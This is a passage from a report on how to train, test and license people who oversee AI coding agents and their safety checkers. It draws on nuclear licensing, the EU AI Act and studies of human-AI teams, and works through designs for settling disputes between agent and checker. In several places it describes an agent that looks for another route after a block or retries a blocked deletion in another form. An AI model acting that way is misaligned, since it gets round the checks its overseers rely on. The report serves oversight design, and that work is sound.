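A simpler solution is to move most of the practice out of live work. Suppose the team runs a short burst of practice in a simulator every month and plants one dispute a quarter in the live system. Over a year, the engineer meets 12 real disputes and four planted ones at work, so only 25 per cent are artificial. Four planted disputes a year are too few to make danger seem common, but the simulator bursts can do that before risky periods. The team can use the planted disputes to check whether an alert still reaches someone who acts on it. No experiment has compared these schedules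 for AI operators, so this split between simulator and live practice is a judgement.

### Exercises mistaken for the real thing

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that warns the United States and Canada of air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. The same picture appeared at other American command centres. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and missile crews went on higher alert. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

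The officers recovered because they could check sources that the training data had not reached. NORAD later built a separate testing facility so that test data would not have to run on the live system.

On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a missile drill for a real attack and sent a live alert to phones across the state. A supervisor had started the drill unannounced during a change of shift. The recorded message opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". The supervisor of the incoming shift had misunderstood who was to take part and was not overseeing the staff on duty.

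The software showed him a confirmation prompt that used the same wording for tests and live alerts. Agency staff realised the mistake within minutes, but they had no correction prepared, and 38 minutes passed before they sent a second message to say there was no missile.

Separating exercises from live controls would have prevented both alarms. An AI team should run its exercises in an isolated copy of the system, with credentials that can't open the production database whatever mistakes the trainee makes. Anthropic's test of human approvers kept the exercise separate from live controls during a working session by changing only the words on the screen.

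Planted prompts must also be kept separate from the agent. If the agent receives a developer's refusal of a planted command, it may start looking for another route, which would change the real work. The software must also bring back the real prompt that the planted one displaced. Otherwise a developer who correctly refuses the planted command may never see the real one, or may unknowingly approve it.

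Exercise staff need a marking they can see and the trainee can't. This could be an identifier attached to the planted event and listed in a register that the duty manager, the security team and the database's owner can look up. If the trainee phones the owner, the owner can then check within seconds whether the event is planted, without relying on a phrase in a recording. Automated systems that respond to alerts need the same marking, so that a planted block doesn't revoke an agent's credentials or page large numbers of staff. Everybody on the incoming shift also has to know who is running the exercise, since the trainee may hand over in the middle of it.

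Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, which shows why the team must prepare a way to stop an exercise before starting it. One person should have the authority and a single control to end the exercise, withdraw every planted message and tell everyone who received one. The team should write that correction in advance. It should test the control before each exercise and use it whenever a real incident begins, because an operator handling a planted dispute and a real one at once may pause the wrong agent.

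## How should operators be tested, and what do the rules require?

A team will probably want to use the results of simulator exercises and planted disputes to decide who is ready to go on call. An operator can score well on the obvious measure, the share of exercises they got right, without any skill. Someone who always sides with the checker scores 100 per cent if the checker is right in every exercise, but 50 per cent if half its objections are false alarms.

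### Separating skill from caution

A useful test includes both harmful and acceptable actions and scores them separately. The operator's hit rate is the share of harmful actions they stop. Their false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions they stop, usually by upholding one of the checker's false alarms.

The measure d′, used earlier to compare radiologists with and without AI, gives the operator's sensitivity, or skill at telling the two kinds of action apart. Here it is the z value of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate. A companion measure, c, describes bias, or how readily the operator halts:

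c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose an operator faces 20 harmful and 20 acceptable actions, and stops 17 of the harmful ones and 4 of the acceptable ones. The rates are 85 and 20 per cent, and their z values are 1.04 and −0.84. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.04 + 0.84, or about 1.88. Bias is −½ × (1.04 − 0.84), or −0.10. Zero is neutral and negative values mean a lean towards halting, so this operator is almost neutral.

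The table compares this operator with three other invented ones. The last three columns show the share of decisions each would get right on tests with different proportions of harmful actions.

| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Cautious | 95% | 41% | 1.87 | 62.6% | 77.0% | 91.4% |
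| Permissive | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Always sides with the checker | 100% | 100% | 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The neutral, cautious and permissive operators are about equally good at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones. But the permissive operator has the highest success rate when harmful actions are rare and the lowest when they are common. If a team compares success rates from tests with different mixes of harmful and acceptable actions, the differences will reflect the mixes more than the operators.

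Rates of 0 or 100 per cent have no finite z value, so scorers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21. For the operator who always sides with the checker, both rates become 97.6 per cent and d′ is still 0.

A high d′ doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the best bias depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. If p is the share of disputed actions that are harmful, H the cost of a needless halt and L the cost of the harm, the best value is:

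c = ln[(1 − p)H / (pL)] / d′

The table gives the average loss over 100 blocks for the earlier case, in which 2 per cent of blocks are correct. A needless halt counts as a loss of 1.

| Response to the blocks | Harm costs 50 | Harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Override every block | 100 | 2,000 |
| Uphold every block | 98 | 98 |
| Hit rate 85%, false-alarm rate 20% | 35 | 320 |
| Same d′, best bias | 34 | 84 |

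When the harm costs 50, the nearly neutral operator loses about a third as much as someone who upholds every block unread, but when the harm costs 1,000, the same operator loses more than three times as much. Extra practice in telling commands apart would help, but it is simpler to tell the operator to halt far more readily. At the best bias (c of about −1.6), the operator would halt three-quarters of the harmless actions and miss one harmful action in 180. The team therefore has to set the costs before the test, and operators need to know them.

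Both measures assume a choice between two responses, but operators can also escalate. If a scorer counts every escalation as a correct halt, someone who escalates everything will have a perfect hit rate. It is better to record escalations separately and check whether the operator could have settled the matter with the evidence and time available.

### How little a few drills prove

Suppose an operator handles 12 exercises correctly in a row. If their true failure rate were 22 per cent, they would still have about a one in 20 chance of doing this. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a failure rate as high as 22 per cent therefore remains possible. For n successes and no failures, the upper limit is:

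highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An operator needs 29 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 90 per cent. If the team allows one failure, the number of exercises rises to 46. Good operators will often fail a test this strict, since someone whose true success rate is 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 exercises without a mistake.

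The numbers apply separately to harmful and acceptable actions, so showing 90 per cent success on both takes at least 58 exercises, 29 of each kind. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than 14 hours. Real work can't replace these exercises, because an operator who meets one dispute a month, with 2 per cent of the objections correct, would need about 120 years to meet 29 correct ones.

Estimates of d′ are just as rough. In the example with 40 disputes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.8. If two operators scored 1.6 and 2.0 on such a test, their ranking would mostly reflect luck.

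The calculation also assumes that the exercises are independent and equally hard. Twelve versions of the database migration are closer to one test repeated than to 12 separate tests, because an operator who has learned where the backup log is will find it every time. A run of successes may show only that the operator knows that migration.

A short test is much more useful for finding a specific weakness than for certifying a success rate. If an operator approves a deletion without opening the table counts, the instructor can correct that mistake without knowing the operator's true failure rate.

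### Testing a team and the whole arrangement

Pooling engineers' results gives a team more data. If ten engineers each pass three exercises, the 30 successes suggest that their average failure rate is below about 10 per cent. This estimate is useful for predicting how the next dispute will go if the engineers share the on-call shifts equally.

But pooling results can hide a weak engineer. If nine never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the team has a one in eight chance of passing all 30 exercises. Pooling can also make people look less skilled than they are. The cautious and permissive operators in the table each have a d′ of about 1.9, but combining their answers gives 77.5 per cent hits and 23 per cent false alarms, a d′ of only 1.5. Teams should calculate d′ for each person, even if only roughly, and then average the results.

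In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, each of the 1,053 testers faced a single dangerous command, so we can learn almost nothing about any one of them. Pooling their responses gives a fairly precise refusal rate for the group, between about 12 and 16 per cent. If they refused harmless prompts at 3 per cent, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which is a strong lean towards approval.

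Even an excellent operator can't stop an agent if the alert goes to someone who is away. Suppose an alert arrives in time 95 per cent of the time, someone answers it 90 per cent of the time, that person decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the stop control works 95 per cent of the time. If these steps fail independently, all four succeed only 73 per cent of the time. A test that starts with the operator already looking at the screen measures only the third step, the operator's decision.

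Adding a person can also weaken a checker. By Anthropic's March figures, auto mode's classifier blocks 83 per cent of harmful actions. If an operator with an 85 per cent hit rate reviewed every block and could override it, the pair would stop only about 71 per cent. If the same operator had a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, they would also clear four-fifths of the needless blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed actions and needless blocks do, and a team can't find out by scoring the operator alone. The team should also plant some harmful actions that the checker passes, and count how many the operator and checker stop together.

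### What to record besides the outcome

A correct decision can come from a guess, so the scorer should also calculate a verification score like the one in the Berlin experiments. For a blocked deletion, the relevant evidence might include the full command, the approved request, the table counts and the backup log. Afterwards, the scorer should ask the operator what the evidence showed.

The time to a safe state, measured from when the first warning is available until the agent can do no further damage, often matters more than the time to a final answer. At Halden, every crew in the masked scenario would have passed a test without a time limit, including the seven that took too long. Teams should also report how many people never reached a safe state, because an average over the rest makes the group look faster than it was.

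The instructor can score a handover by questioning the receiver and counting how many of the essential facts they know. It should count as a more serious failure if the receiver wrongly believes that someone has verified the backup than if they know that nobody has.

Calibration means that people who say they are 90 per cent sure are right about 90 per cent of the time. Operators can state after each decision how sure they are that it was right. The Brier score then measures the error:

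Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who always claims 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.25, the same as someone who always claims 50 per cent. If they had claimed 70 per cent, they would have scored 0.21. Overconfidence is dangerous in an operator because a person who feels certain has little reason to call the database's owner. Measuring calibration takes many cases, because even a perfectly calibrated person who claims 90 per cent confidence in each of ten decisions will get three or more wrong about 7 per cent of the time.

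### How the United States licenses reactor operators

The nuclear industry has dealt with these problems for decades. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, anyone who works the controls of an American power reactor needs a personal licence from the NRC, except for trainees under supervision and some staff who handle fuel. An operator's licence allows its holder to work the controls, and a senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other operators.

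Candidates must complete their employer's training and make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (how its chain reaction is growing or shrinking), either at the plant or in a simulator. They then take a written examination and an operating test. The written examination draws on 14 subjects, including how control and safety systems fail. Senior operators also answer questions on assessing the plant's condition and choosing the right procedure.

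The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a session that normally takes place in a simulator. It samples 13 abilities, such as recognising and acting on alarms, interpreting instrument readings, and working as part of the control-room team. Plants may prepare both the written and operating tests, subject to the NRC's approval, but may grade only the written one. The rules on test integrity forbid any activity, intentional or not, that affects the fair and consistent running of a test, or would have affected it if nobody had noticed.

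The usual simulator copies a particular plant's control room and lets operators follow that plant's procedures. If candidates use it for their five required changes, its model must match the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The plant must keep testing the simulator and correct any differences it finds. An AI team needs to do the same each time a vendor updates the agent or the checker.

#### Critical tasks

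Examiners need to know in advance what counts as failure. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (current revision 2021) requires clear limits for each critical task, which is an action the operator must get right. Its example of a badly written task is to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply, because the task sets no lower limit. The NRC advises examiners to ask how an operator could fail the task as well as how they could complete it.

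"Pause the agent if a deletion is in dispute" has the same flaw, but an examiner can mark an operator on "Pause the agent before it tries the deletion in another form."

Under the same standards, a mistake is a significant deficiency if it triggers the reactor's automatic protection and the expected response would have avoided that. Similarly, an operator of an AI system who approves a harmful command should lose marks even if a hard block then stops the command.

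A critical task may depend on one simple act. In comments on the draft standards, the Comanche Peak plant in Texas (CPNPP) objected to a rule that individual task tests must contain at least two critical steps. After a small coolant leak, for example, the critical step is stopping the reactor coolant pumps once the criteria are met. Similarly, a scorer who gives every step of a migration exercise equal marks could pass someone who did everything except pause the agent.

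The NRC included its revised method for choosing critical tasks in a review of how well the new standards work, so it does not treat the method as settled.

#### Staying licensed

| Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|
| Operating test | Every year |
| Written examination | Every two years |
| Requalification programme | Continuous, in cycles of up to 24 months |
| Time on shift | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
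| Licence renewal | Every six years |

The standard requalification programme includes a long list of malfunctions. Operators practise handling coolant leaks and loss of electrical power every year. They practise others every two years, such as a failed nuclear instrument or a fault in an automatic control system. A plant can replace the standard lectures, practice and evaluations with its own programme if that programme is based on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves it.

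The list includes both parts of the masked accident at Halden, with steam generator leaks practised every year and a broken main steam pipe every two years. A crew could practise each separately without learning how one hides the signs of the other. An AI team compiling a similar list should include some combinations, such as a checker outage during a harmful migration.

Under the NRC's inspection guidance, inspectors also aim to observe operators both in the control room and in requalification training every quarter, though they may postpone these observations.

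#### What follows a failure

A candidate who fails the initial examination can apply again two months after the refusal. The wait is six months after a second refusal and two years after each later one. Every new application must describe the extra training the candidate has had, and the employer must certify that the candidate is ready. Someone who passed one part and failed the other can ask the NRC to excuse them from repeating the part they passed.

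If a licensed operator fails a requalification test, the NRC may require more training, and proof that the operator completed it, before they return to licensed duties. The standard programme must offer an accelerated course to anyone whose evaluations clearly show a need. The plant records the test answers, the results and any retraining, and keeps these records until the licence is due for renewal.

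Operators who haven't worked enough shifts in a quarter lose their active status even if they have passed every test. To regain it, they must work at least 40 hours under supervision in the position they will fill, including a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers.

#### How much of this suits AI operators

One operating test a year can't establish that an operator's failure rate is low, as the table of successes shows. The NRC combines the tests with recent work experience, continuous training, written procedures and observation. The regulations are evidence of what a regulator considers prudent, but they don't show how much each part contributes to safety.

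These rules are also designed for accidents far worse than most software failures. A company whose developers use agents for ordinary coding could not justify 40 hours of supervised work after every long holiday. But using critical tasks with clear limits takes few resources, as does requiring people to retrain after a serious error before going back on call. Teams whose agents can destroy production data could also ask for recent practice and a supervised return after time away.

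An NRC licence is valid only for the facility named on it, because knowledge of one control room may not carry over to another. An AI team could similarly authorise people for a particular combination of agent, checker and system, and review the authorisation when any of the three changes substantially.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put their names to them, and on deployers, which use the systems in their work. Three of its articles directly concern operators. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), rewrote one of these articles and postponed the other two.

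| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Now, in its amended form |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

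So in December 2026, only Article 4 binds organisations. The other two apply from the earlier date to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from the later date to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

#### Article 4: literacy

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. These measures must take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, and of the setting in which they will use the system. Organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

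Legislators made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They still describe AI literacy as a strategic priority, and the European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. But Article 4 sets no test, pass mark or refresher interval. A company could probably argue that a short course satisfies it, even if its operators had never practised handling a dispute between an agent and its checker.

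#### Articles 14 and 26: oversight

Article 14 is more relevant to operator training. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state.

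Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the Berlin experiments suggest that awareness alone is not enough. The article does not prevent a provider from also recommending practice with failures.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. Deployers may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

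Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority and support matter because a responder at OpenAI, however competent, could not have stopped an evaluation without the right to do so. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. They must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months, which would give them records to replay in exercises.

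Neither article mentions a second system that checks the first or says what an overseer should do when two systems disagree. Both let providers and deployers decide what competence means and how to test it. The hit rates, time limits and handover scores described above could be evidence of competence, but the Act doesn't require them.

Many AI operators will remain outside these two articles even after the new dates. A coding agent doing ordinary software work would not normally count as high-risk. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply, it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. But such systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

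### What AI developers have published

Where the law sets no standard, how well an AI company's operators prepare depends on the company's own procedures. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert is close to a critical task, because an examiner could clearly mark whether an operator met it. But the company's account of the June alert leaves out how it had trained the responders.

Anthropic's study with hired testers did not test whether the company's own reviewers or on-call staff were qualified. Both companies could make their results much more informative by publishing how often their operators halt harmful activity, how often they halt acceptable activity, and how long they take to reach a safe state.

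## When is training the wrong remedy?

A company that tests its operators properly may find that they make its checker less effective, because even a skilled operator will sometimes override a correct block. More practice would make these mistakes rarer, but taking away the power to override would prevent them.

### The case for taking the decision away

People are often worse at a task than the system they oversee. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the hired testers did.

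The pattern extends well beyond coding. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. When the AI was stronger, the shortfall was 0.54.

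One of these experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

The same team studied generative AI and found an average shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the 0.35 figure is provisional. But the two sets of studies barely overlap, which suggests that newer models have not removed the shortfall.

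Adding a person improves an automated system only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. In the hotel experiment, people introduced four more errors per hundred decisions than they corrected. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) develops this idea formally and applies it to seven clinical case studies. It describes a "dominance trap", in which people correct the AI less because it performs much better than they do, so adding them improves the results little.

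For blocked actions, rescues and spoiled decisions have different costs. Let q be the share of blocks that are correct, h the operator's hit rate and f their false-alarm rate. As before, H is the cost of a needless halt and L the cost of the harm. An operator who reviews every block does better than a rule that upholds every block if:

(1 − q)(1 − f)H > q(1 − h)L

An operator who can overrule the checker does better than a rule of always obeying its blocks only if clearing needless blocks saves more than the harm done by clearing correct ones. If 2 per cent of blocks are correct, and the operator upholds 85 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the needless ones, the operator beats the rule only while the harm from clearing a correct block is less than about 261 times as bad as a needless halt. Counting the operator's time would lower that limit.

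Some disputes also end before anyone can investigate them. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen had 36 seconds before the collision, and a coding agent can finish an upload in less. Training might shorten an investigation by minutes, but that doesn't help if the harm takes two seconds.

A reviewer can also make a bad system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The requirement then gives a false sense of security, helps agencies justify faulty tools, and shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the front-line staff who use it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him explaining that oversight can be poor because reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

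Green rejects the assumption that people can perform the oversight agencies plan for them. He proposes that agencies first show evidence of this ability and then submit the plan to public review. He writes about government, but a software company can make the same mistake by listing "human approval" as a safeguard without measuring what its approvers catch. His proposal still leaves room for operators who have passed a good test.

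### Exceptions and replies

The averages in the 2024 meta-analysis hide large differences. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. In a bird-identification task with the same design as the hotel experiment, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

Combinations also did better at creating content (0.19 above the better of the two) than at making decisions (0.27 below). The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, and settling a dispute is a decision, so the gain gives little reason for optimism here. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, but the negative result for generative AI makes it hard to read that as a lasting improvement.

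*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) is the reply that matters most for training. Linda Onnasch, a co-author, also worked on the Berlin spacecraft experiments. The team re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback.

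| Conditions in which people saw the AI's explanations | Results | Average against the better of human or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

People may therefore have done badly because they had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong, but the evidence for this is thin. The interval for the feedback group includes zero, and no study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. On-call engineers also seldom find out whether a blocked command would have done harm. A rehearsal can show them, which is a reason to train operators before concluding that they can't help.

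Most of these experiments pair one person with one AI system. When an AI system and its checker disagree, a fixed rule could choose between their verdicts instead of an operator, so the operator has to outperform the best such rule on the disputed cases alone. Nobody seems to have run that comparison for coding agents.

### The case for keeping a trained operator

In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example of what a person can add, a formula may predict very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can do better. When a person rightly overrules the algorithm, Campagner and colleagues call it a "broken leg" case.

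In Meehl's example, the person helps by knowing about the leg. The case for human judgment is often stated instead as an argument about novelty, that people cope better than a machine with situations outside its experience. But unfamiliar situations confuse people too. In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, which *Confirmation bias* describes, human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three tasks, even when the examples were unlike those in the AI's training data.

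Green cites an encouraging case of this kind from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a child-welfare tool display wrong risk scores. The staff who handled the calls overrode the wrong scores more often than the right ones. They had heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had more information than the score alone. A developer who knows what they meant by "clean up old branches" is in the same position.

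Shared error is a harder case, because a rule for settling disputes can't help when the AI system and its checker make the same mistake. In the migration exercise, only the warehouse's phone call revealed the problem. This argues for having someone who watches outcomes, hears complaints and can stop the agent, which is a different job from deciding whether to uphold the checker's blocks.

The remaining argument is accountability, which is weaker when the operator lacks real control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) answer critics such as Green by asking what an overseer needs to reduce risk. They list the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. An operator whose stop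 button doesn't work, or who has only a rule label to go on, lacks at least one of those three and is therefore hard to blame fairly.

Training mainly supplies knowledge. It can't connect a stop button or give a junior engineer the authority to halt a senior colleague's job. Sterz and colleagues also describe a job so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it, and they would consider oversight there ineffective no matter how willing the overseer was. In these situations the organisation should change the job before paying for a course.

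### What could replace the operator

| Design | What happens in a dispute | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence rule | One system wins, as decided in advance | The favoured system is wrong, or people don't follow the rule |
| Default halt | Work stops until somebody shows that it is safe | Stopping does damage, or frequent halts lead people to disable it |
| Third checker | Another system breaks the tie | It makes the same error as the first |
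| Automatic execution | Software carries out the safer instruction | A faulty instruction takes effect at machine speed |
| Explanatory display | A person decides with more information | The explanation is persuasive and wrong |

A precedence rule takes few resources to introduce, and everyone can know it beforehand. It works best when one system is reliably better on a recognisable kind of dispute, as TCAS is when two aircraft are about to collide. Compliance was poor for years after the TCAS rule changed, which shows that a written rule still depends on people following it under pressure.

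Halting by default requires less skill from the operator, who only has to justify continuing. Designers must decide how much to stop. Claude Code blocks the single action and lets the agent look for another route, whereas OpenAI's new policy pauses the whole activity. The wider halt protects better against an agent that keeps trying, but it interrupts more harmless work. After either kind of halt, someone still has to decide whether to restart.

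#### Adding a third checker

A two-out-of-three vote is less useful than it looks because the agent has in effect already voted for the action by proposing it, so the action stops only if both checkers object. The designer could instead let either checker stop it. The table uses the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode and assumes that a second checker has the same rates. The correlated rows use the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models on a different task.

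| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 17% | 0.4% |
| Both must object, independent errors | 31% | 0.002% |
| Both must object, correlated errors | 23% | 0.22% |
| Either can stop, independent errors | 3% | 0.8% |
| Either can stop, correlated errors | 11% | 0.58% |

When the checkers' errors are correlated, both arrangements perform more like a single checker. Letting either checker stop the action still cuts misses from 17 to 11 per cent, but a designer who assumed independent errors would have expected 3 per cent.

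Campagner and colleagues analyse the same two rules for a doctor and an AI. They note that requiring consensus can be more accurate when a disease is rare, and acting on either alarm can be more accurate when it is common. Accuracy is a poor guide if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt. With correlated errors, stopping the action only when both checkers object makes the fewest mistakes, but the total harm from misses and needless halts is about a fifth higher than with one checker. Letting either checker stop the action makes the total about a fifth lower than with one checker.

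#### Automatic execution

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes an autopilot function that the manufacturer introduced because pilots followed TCAS advisories badly. In the usual procedure in IATA guidance, pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the advisory themselves. On Airbus aircraft with the newer function, the autopilot can fly it while the crew watch, and they can take over at any time.

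In more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on for 91 per cent of advisories. That shows they accept the function, but it doesn't measure how many collisions the function prevents. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* used simulated encounters to estimate the benefit for all types of airliner, and found that safety improved significantly if the automatic response began within four seconds. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, set conditions for such systems, including that pilots must be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

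Crews still need training despite the automation. When Airbus published its article, just over 30 per cent of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on, and it can fail even when it is on. Airbus therefore wants crews to practise both procedures, and says that evidence-based training programmes recommend TCAS practice at least once every three years.

The 737 MAX shows the opposite risk. Its MCAS software also acted without waiting for the pilots, but it relied on one faulty sensor. Automatic execution makes sense only when designers know in advance which action is safer and have good reason to trust the source of the instruction. For a coding agent, the safer action is usually to stop, although it might sometimes be to cut a network connection or revoke a credential.

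#### Better displays

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 0.5 (confidence carries no information) to 1 (perfect separation), each increase of 0.1 went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the person or the AI alone.

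A team should display a checker's confidence only after testing whether it falls when the checker is wrong. Even then, a display can't provide a fact that neither system has. A link to the backup log would probably help an operator more than another paragraph from the agent.

Dividing the work between the operator and the system may be more promising than explaining the system's work to the operator. In the review of generative AI, studies that gave people and the AI different parts of a task tended to report better results, although other features of those studies could be responsible. For example, a coding tool could have the checker judge whether a command is destructive, and the tool could ask the user only which branches they meant.

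### Assigning a disagreement

A team can sort the disputes it expects before they happen, starting with whether a person could decide in time. To estimate this, the team can add up how long the alert takes to reach someone, how long that person needs to investigate and how long the remedy takes, using the slower results from drills. If the total is longer than the time before harm occurs, the team should not leave the decision to a person.

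The next question is whether the team can safely halt the work, which it can if it can restart later with little loss. The question after that is whether the operator could get evidence that neither the AI system nor its checker used. Without such evidence, the operator can only guess which one is right.

| Person in time? | Halt safe? | Independent evidence? | Assign the dispute to |
|---|---|---|---|
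| No | Yes | Yes or no | Automatic halt |
| No | No | Yes or no | Precedence rule, carried out automatically if possible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic halt, then a trained person |
| Yes | Yes | No | Automatic halt, until new evidence turns up |
| Yes | No | Yes | Trained person, with a rule for a missed deadline |
| Yes | No | No | Precedence rule |

How long an assignment should last depends on how often the dispute comes up. If it comes up often, people will start approving it by habit, but the team will also collect enough cases to write and test a rule. According to the earlier table, the team needs 59 correct results in a row to show that a rule fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Collecting them takes just over a year if the dispute comes up weekly and about five years if it comes up monthly. Rare disputes that reach a person need rehearsals instead. If the possible harm is too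 small to justify rehearsals, the team should choose a halt or a simple rule.

The order of these questions is a judgement, and no study has tested the scheme as a whole.

#### The public upload

In the case from Anthropic at the beginning, an agent proposed to publish an internal report on a public site. The upload would finish in seconds, before anyone could investigate. Deleting the report afterwards wouldn't remove copies that others had made, whereas a halt would leave it where it was. Under the test, this dispute therefore calls for an automatic halt.

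The user is the right person to ask because they know what they intended, and they can still release the report later if they did want it public. This doesn't require a simulator course. Blocked uploads are also common enough that a team can learn which company servers the classifier keeps failing to recognise and write rules for them.

#### The migration with a filling disk

In the invented migration where the checker is wrong, the disk will be full in 24 minutes and the deletion takes four. Suppose drills show that the on-call engineer answers within three minutes and needs 12 more to compare the tables and confirm the permission. Including the deletion, the total is 19 minutes, so a person can decide in time. Halting is not safe because the disk keeps filling. The table counts and the backup log are independent evidence, and the dispute is rare. A trained engineer should make this decision,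 and regular rehearsals for it are justified.

The engineer also needs a rule for minute 20. If nobody has verified the copy by then, the team should keep the old table and close the shop in an orderly way, since reopening the shop is easier than recovering lost orders.

At three in the morning the same engineer might take 12 minutes to answer, which brings the total to 28 minutes. Under the test, a rule should then make the decision instead of the engineer. Training the engineer to investigate twice as fast would save six minutes, but the total would still be 22, leaving almost no margin. If the migration instead requested the deletion when the disk was 85 per cent full, the dispute would begin an hour before the disk filled up, and even an engineer who was slow to answer would have time to check.
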